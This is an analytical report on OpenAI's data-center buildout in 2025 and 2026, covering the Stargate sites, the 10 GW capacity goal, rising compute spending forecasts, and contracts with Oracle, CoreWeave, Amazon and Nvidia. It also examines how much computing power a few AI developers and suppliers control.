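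There is a good case for renting, since OpenAI needs computing power and can get it without owning buildings. But Gardizy's account suggests that OpenAI fell back on renting after a year of trying to build, and that the attempt was expensive. Its gross margin in 2025 came in below expectations because it had to buy computing power at high prices at the last minute.

In March 2026 OpenAI reorganized its infrastructure staff to suit the new approach. The Information first reported the change. Three groups, for data center design, commercial partnerships and facility operations, now reported to Katti instead of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Keith Heyde, the director of physical infrastructure and a strong supporter of building in-house, had already left.

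Katti also defended the company's record, calling Stargate an "umbrella brand" and writing that OpenAI had ended 2025 with 2 GW of capacity available, according to *Stargate's Rocky Path* (2026), a blog repost. The Deep Dive reports a similar figure from the company, 1.9 GW, more than triple the previous year's. Abilene had only two buildings in use at that point, so nearly all of this capacity must have come from data centers outside the original venture.

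### Did OpenAI reach 10 GW?

In July 2025, OpenAI first described its January commitment as 10 GW over four years. In September, it said it was on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of that year. According to Gardizy, OpenAI missed that goal, which was for commitments through SoftBank and Oracle. Chen, in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, puts the amount secured at about 7.5 GW.

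In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, years ahead of its 2029 deadline, after adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. Added to the earlier 7.5 GW, that makes about 10.5 GW. However, 2 GW of the new capacity came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Without Amazon, the total would be about 8.5 GW.

The two reports count different contracts, so both can be right. OpenAI missed a goal that depended on SoftBank and Oracle, then met a broader one four months later. In *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, Siegler accused the company of changing the terms of its goal. That is a fair description of the accounting, but the change matters less for OpenAI's supply, because Amazon's gigawatts are as useful as Oracle's if they can run the same work.

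A bigger problem is that it is unclear whether the 10 GW refers to total power or only IT power. Epoch AI's projections for the seven US Stargate sites add up to at most 9.6 GW, including cooling. At the Texas and Michigan sites for which both figures are known, IT power is about 70% of the total. If that holds everywhere, the seven sites would have about 6.7 GW of IT power. SoftBank and Oracle therefore nearly got OpenAI to 10 GW on their own if the goal counted total power, but were about a third short if it counted only IT power. Either way, the goal was for contracted capacity, most of which was years from running.

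### The other sites in late 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at all six US sites outside Abilene. Later reports show progress at some of them.

| Site | Developer | Expected chip owner | Planned total power | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Construction well underway in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 |
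| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | First steel beams in March 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building framed and partly roofed in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

In November, Texas approved an on-site plant for the Shackelford County campus with 620 gas engines and a capacity of 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit, for 709 MW, would have met less than half of the campus's power needs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects that the New Mexico site will be fully built at the end of 2028.

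The Lordstown project has gone the worst. In September 2025 OpenAI said that SoftBank had broken ground there and was on track to open the data center in 2026. Five months later, satellite images showed cleared land but no large data center under construction. The site is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and the town has since banned future data centers.

OpenAI has also pulled back abroad. It paused a British project, blaming regulations and energy costs, but the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that only OpenAI's "financing environment" had changed. In Norway, Microsoft took over the lease that OpenAI had planned to sign, and OpenAI will rent computing power there from Microsoft.

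OpenAI's plans in the United States kept growing. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported a 3.2 GW project in Georgia. The $30 billion budget comes to about $9 billion per GW, which almost certainly leaves out most of the chips.

The largest project is in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium plant. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power there for 20 years, more than the estimated IT power of all seven earlier US sites combined. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, as in Milam County. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and OpenAI will pay only as SB Energy completes capacity, according to OpenAI (2026).

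Here Nvidia is lending its credit to a tenant that lenders don't fully trust, as Oracle did in 2025. It is backing the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, with an option on the remaining 3.75 GW, according to SB Energy (2026). Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of any loss in value if OpenAI drops the lease, no other tenant replaces it and SB Energy has to sell the site. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes that figure to the Journal. The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, which gives the company an obvious reason to take the risk. Even with the guarantee, OpenAI says the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

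## Contracts, spending forecasts and the concentration of computing power

OpenAI can pay for leases like the one in Ohio only if its revenue grows about as fast as it has forecast to investors. The Information obtained several versions of those forecasts in 2025 and 2026, and projected computing costs rose in each new version.

### From $320 billion to $856 billion

In February 2025, Cory Weinberg, Jon Victor and Gardizy reported in The Information that OpenAI expected the Stargate venture to support three-quarters of its computing by 2030. Microsoft would handle most of it until then. Microsoft's share would fall, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate pivot highlights rift with Microsoft over future AI computing needs*, OpenAI's spending with Microsoft would still rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $28 billion in 2028. Data Center Dynamics adds that the $28 billion was based on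 contracts the two companies had already signed.

OpenAI was aiming for about 8 GW by 2030. The summaries don't make clear whether this target covered its whole fleet or only Stargate. OpenAI's total would have been about 8 GW in the first case, including 6 GW from Stargate, and nearly 11 GW in the second. Both totals are far below the 30 GW that OpenAI had set as its 2030 target by April 2026, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026).

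The February 2025 forecast put the cost of training and running models at over $320 billion from 2025 to 2030, about half of it for training. Seven months later, Sri Muppidi reported that OpenAI would spend an additional $100 billion on backup servers. In *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers*, Kachwala and Bajwa (2025) relayed for Reuters that this was on top of $350 billion for renting servers from 2025 through 2030. Together, the two amounts came to $450 billion.

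The article also gave an average of $85 billion a year over the next five years, although $450 billion over six years averages $75 billion. The two figures roughly agree if the five years exclude 2025, because five years at $85 billion total $425 billion. That leaves $25 billion for 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing.

OpenAI planned to use these servers, so the word "backup" is slightly misleading. Its executives called them "monetizable", meaning they would bring in extra revenue through research breakthroughs or surges in usage. Muppidi's example in The Information was March 2025, when a new image feature in ChatGPT became so popular that OpenAI had to limit its use. Friar told investors that the company was "massively compute constrained" and regularly delayed launches because it lacked servers.

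In February 2026, The Information reported a new total of $665 billion through 2030, 48% more than the earlier figure, which Wallstreetcn gives as $450 billion. The real increase was probably a little larger, since the older total included 2025 and the new one most likely did not.

The summary box of The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* mistakenly calls the $665 billion "cash burn". Cash burn is what a company loses after counting its revenue, and the article's table puts it at $218 billion from 2026 through 2029. Conversely, the headline of Wong (2025), *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, mislabels cash burn as spending.

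Reuters reported a different total that same month, citing a source who said OpenAI was targeting roughly $600 billion in computing spending through 2030, according to CGTN's *OpenAI sees $600 billion in compute spending through 2030* (2026). This was probably a rounder or narrower figure for the same plan. The source seems to have used terms loosely, since the story also says that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025 against a target of $9 billion, which are the cash burn figures from The Information's forecasts.

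OpenAI presented the $600 billion as a moderation of its plans. It was a reduction only in comparison with the sum of the company's announced deals, which the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put at $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. It was a third higher than OpenAI's own forecast from five months earlier.

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the forecast had risen to about $750 billion through 2030 because of new cloud agreements. The spending had also caused tension between Altman and Friar, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this figure covers "infrastructure" as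 well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

| Reported | Forecast | Years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | over $320 billion | 2025–2030 | Training and running models |
| September 2025 | $450 billion | 2025–2030 | Server rental, including $100 billion for backup |
| February 2026 (The Information) | $665 billion | through 2030 | Training and running models |
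| February 2026 (Reuters) | about $600 billion | through 2030 | Total computing |
| July 2026 (Wall Street Journal) | about $750 billion | through 2030 | Computing power |
| September 2026 (Financial Times) | about $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Computing and infrastructure |

The July presentation projected a cash burn of $278 billion through 2030, down from roughly $305 billion in a May forecast. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. But this mostly spreads the cost over time, because OpenAI pays the partners back in rent. The July projection also depends on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

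### The CoreWeave contract

In March 2025, shortly before going public, the GPU cloud provider CoreWeave announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion to supply OpenAI, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave in $11.9B AI Infrastructure Deal with OpenAI* (2025). The contract runs for five years. OpenAI also received CoreWeave stock that The Information expected to be worth $350 million at the public offering. The stock works like a 3% discount, except its value moves with CoreWeave's share price.

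Ten days later, Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of capacity, which OpenAI then took. Both Microsoft and CoreWeave declined to comment. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, had called the OpenAI contract "net new", which may be accurate, since Microsoft had not committed to buying the capacity.

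Semafor took Microsoft's decision as a sign that big technology companies were becoming more selective about AI spending. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft no longer needed to rent computers on OpenAI's behalf, because it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI two months earlier.

In May, CoreWeave disclosed that OpenAI had expanded its contract by up to $4 billion through 2029, Ludlow (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*. OpenAI added another $6.5 billion in September, bringing the total value of its CoreWeave contracts to $22.4 billion by Tunguz's count.

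### Amazon, Google and the chipmakers

OpenAI's other 2025 deals vary in how binding they are. The Google and Amazon deals are signed cloud contracts. The value of the Google contract is undisclosed, and the Amazon contract was originally worth $38 billion over seven years. OpenAI and Amazon have since expanded their contract to $138 billion over eight years, according to Freedom Broker's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report.

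OpenAI's September 2025 agreement with Nvidia was a letter of intent for 10 GW of data centers, in which Nvidia pledged to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia had invested much less by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon. The Ohio campus is probably the firmest successor to the 10 GW plan, since Nvidia's guarantee there gives it a large financial stake in OpenAI's lease.

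Broadcom and OpenAI had only a term sheet for deploying 10 GW of custom chips. AMD signed an agreement with OpenAI covering 6 GW, but those chips still need data centers. In November 2026, more than a year after the AMD deal, the partners publicly named the first cloud provider, TensorWave. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will supply 457 MW, under 8% of the 6 GW, over six years starting in the first half of 2027.

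Adding the chip deals to the cloud contracts could count the same capacity twice, because a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center can appear in both companies' announcements. Amazon's and Nvidia's investments in OpenAI also make the contracts weaker evidence of demand, since OpenAI will use some of that money to pay them for computing.

### Oracle's margins

In October 2025, The Information published "Internal Oracle Data Show Financial Challenge of Renting Out Nvidia Chips", by Gardizy, Anita Ramaswamy and Weinberg. In the three months to August 2025, Oracle made about 14 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue from renting out Nvidia chips. That margin is low for a cloud business and raised doubts about how much Oracle would earn from OpenAI.

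Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied that Oracle's AI cloud would be "wonderfully profitable". Nvidia sells Oracle the chips, so Huang has an interest in saying so. But his reply does not contradict the article, which was about current margins. A cloud provider has high costs when it opens a data center, and its margin can improve once a customer is paying for all of the center's capacity.

Oracle's later results leave the question open, because even fast growth would be a poor return on so much borrowing if margins were thin. Its cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% to $7.4 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), a vendor's blog post updated since publication. Oracle's capital spending that quarter was $28.5 billion, nearly four times that revenue. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating in July to just above junk.

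### How much computing a few AI developers control

Deals of this size can concentrate computing power in the hands of the AI developers that use it or the companies that supply it, and can leave a supplier dependent on one customer. The evidence for each of these effects is different.

OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together with Anthropic and xAI, it used 20% to 30%. The total is probably still below half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the chips sold were already running.

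The estimates count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. The world total of chips sold tripled in that year to about 20 million. On these figures, OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose from about 6% to 8.5%, so computing power was becoming more concentrated, but from a low level.

Epoch AI also gives an example, which it calls naïve, of what would happen if the trend continued. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and grow a third faster than that total, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. But they could keep up that pace only while other users still had a large share to lose. After that, their growth would depend on how many chips the industry could make.

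Anthropic is also gaining control of computing power. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, against OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so the gap may have been narrower. In February 2026, Gardizy reported in The Information that Anthropic had discussed securing at least 10 GW. Anthropic has since agreed to rent computing power from another leading developer, xAI, taking all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

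### How few companies supply it

OpenAI has spread its computing across more suppliers. It had one cloud provider in early 2024, and it now buys from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon and rents from SB Energy. In January 2026 Gardizy described a new wave of small cloud companies, including Nscale, which was raising billions to build for OpenAI, and Fluidstack, which was doing the same for Anthropic. By September both AI companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW because the gigawatt projects were running late, according to Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026). OpenAI's Georgia project is the first data center for which it is the lead developer and designer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026).

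OpenAI has added suppliers, but its business is not evenly spread among them. The contracts with published values total about $710 billion: $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. Oracle and Microsoft together account for 77% of that. The percentage is rough because the contracts run over different periods and the total leaves out Google and SB Energy, but small providers clearly have only a small part of OpenAI's business.

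Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $700 billion. Epoch AI expected the world total to approach $1 trillion a year.

Nvidia's position has changed least. It makes most of the chips that OpenAI's cloud providers rent out, so switching from Microsoft to Oracle or CoreWeave did little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on it. Nvidia also finances its customers. The Information described how Nvidia "seeded" CoreWeave's rise, and Deutscher reports that Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. AMD's and Broadcom's chips could weaken Nvidia's position, but little of that capacity was running by late 2026.

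### Suppliers that depend on one customer

Microsoft accounted for nearly two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, Ludlow reported from a company filing. The OpenAI contracts reduced that dependence, but the change may have been smaller than it appeared. In a video for CoreWeave's public offering, Altman called the company "one of our earliest and largest compute partners", so OpenAI was already using its computers while Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Some of CoreWeave's revenue from Microsoft was therefore probably for computing that OpenAI used. If so, OpenAI went from being an indirect customer to a direct one, with weaker credit than Microsoft. CoreWeave has since gained another big customer through a larger contract with Meta.

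Oracle depends on OpenAI for much of its backlog, the revenue that customers have signed for but Oracle has yet to earn. The backlog was $455 billion in September 2025, and a $300 billion contract with OpenAI would be 66% of that. This share measures something different from CoreWeave's figure, because most of the money was years away. If OpenAI failed to pay, Oracle would lose future revenue that it had already begun borrowing against.

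Oracle's backlog had grown to $664 billion by the end of August 2026. If OpenAI still accounted for $300 billion of that, its share had fallen to 45%. The Journal reported in July that the Oracle contract was for 6 GW, up from 4.5 GW. At the same price per gigawatt, 6 GW would mean $400 billion and a share of 60%. However, the 6 GW figure may simply include Abilene's 1.2 GW, which would bring the original 4.5 GW to 5.7 GW.

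IntuitionLabs also gives 2027 as the contract's starting date. The five years would then run into 2032, which would explain why OpenAI's payments seemed too low to reach $300 billion by 2030. A 2027 start also means that Oracle will not know for some time whether OpenAI can pay. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026 was almost $50 billion, from which it also has to pay its other suppliers.

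### Contracted and running capacity

OpenAI's running capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Friar published the 2025 figure in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). The 10 GW that OpenAI announced in April was capacity it had signed contracts for, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). That was more than five times its running capacity at the end of 2025.

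OpenAI has not published a newer total. The best later figure is for Abilene alone, where Epoch AI lists 618 MW of IT power for September 2026, about 400 MW more than at the end of 2025. For OpenAI to reach the total of 5 to 6 GW that some forecasters expected by the end of 2026, most of the growth would have to come from other data centers.

At the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt of computing capacity. At that ratio, its revenue in September 2026 implies just under 5 GW, a rough estimate that fits the forecasts. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which is also consistent with the forecasts. But if OpenAI was short of servers, as its search for small sites suggests, it may have earned more from each gigawatt than before, and its actual capacity would be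 lower.

The contracted computing capacity will take longer to build. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, but several of its largest sites will not be complete until 2028 or later. In September 2026 Oracle issued a force majeure notice for the New Mexico site, a formal warning that events outside its control might cause a delay. Oracle cited the power supply but said the project was still on schedule.
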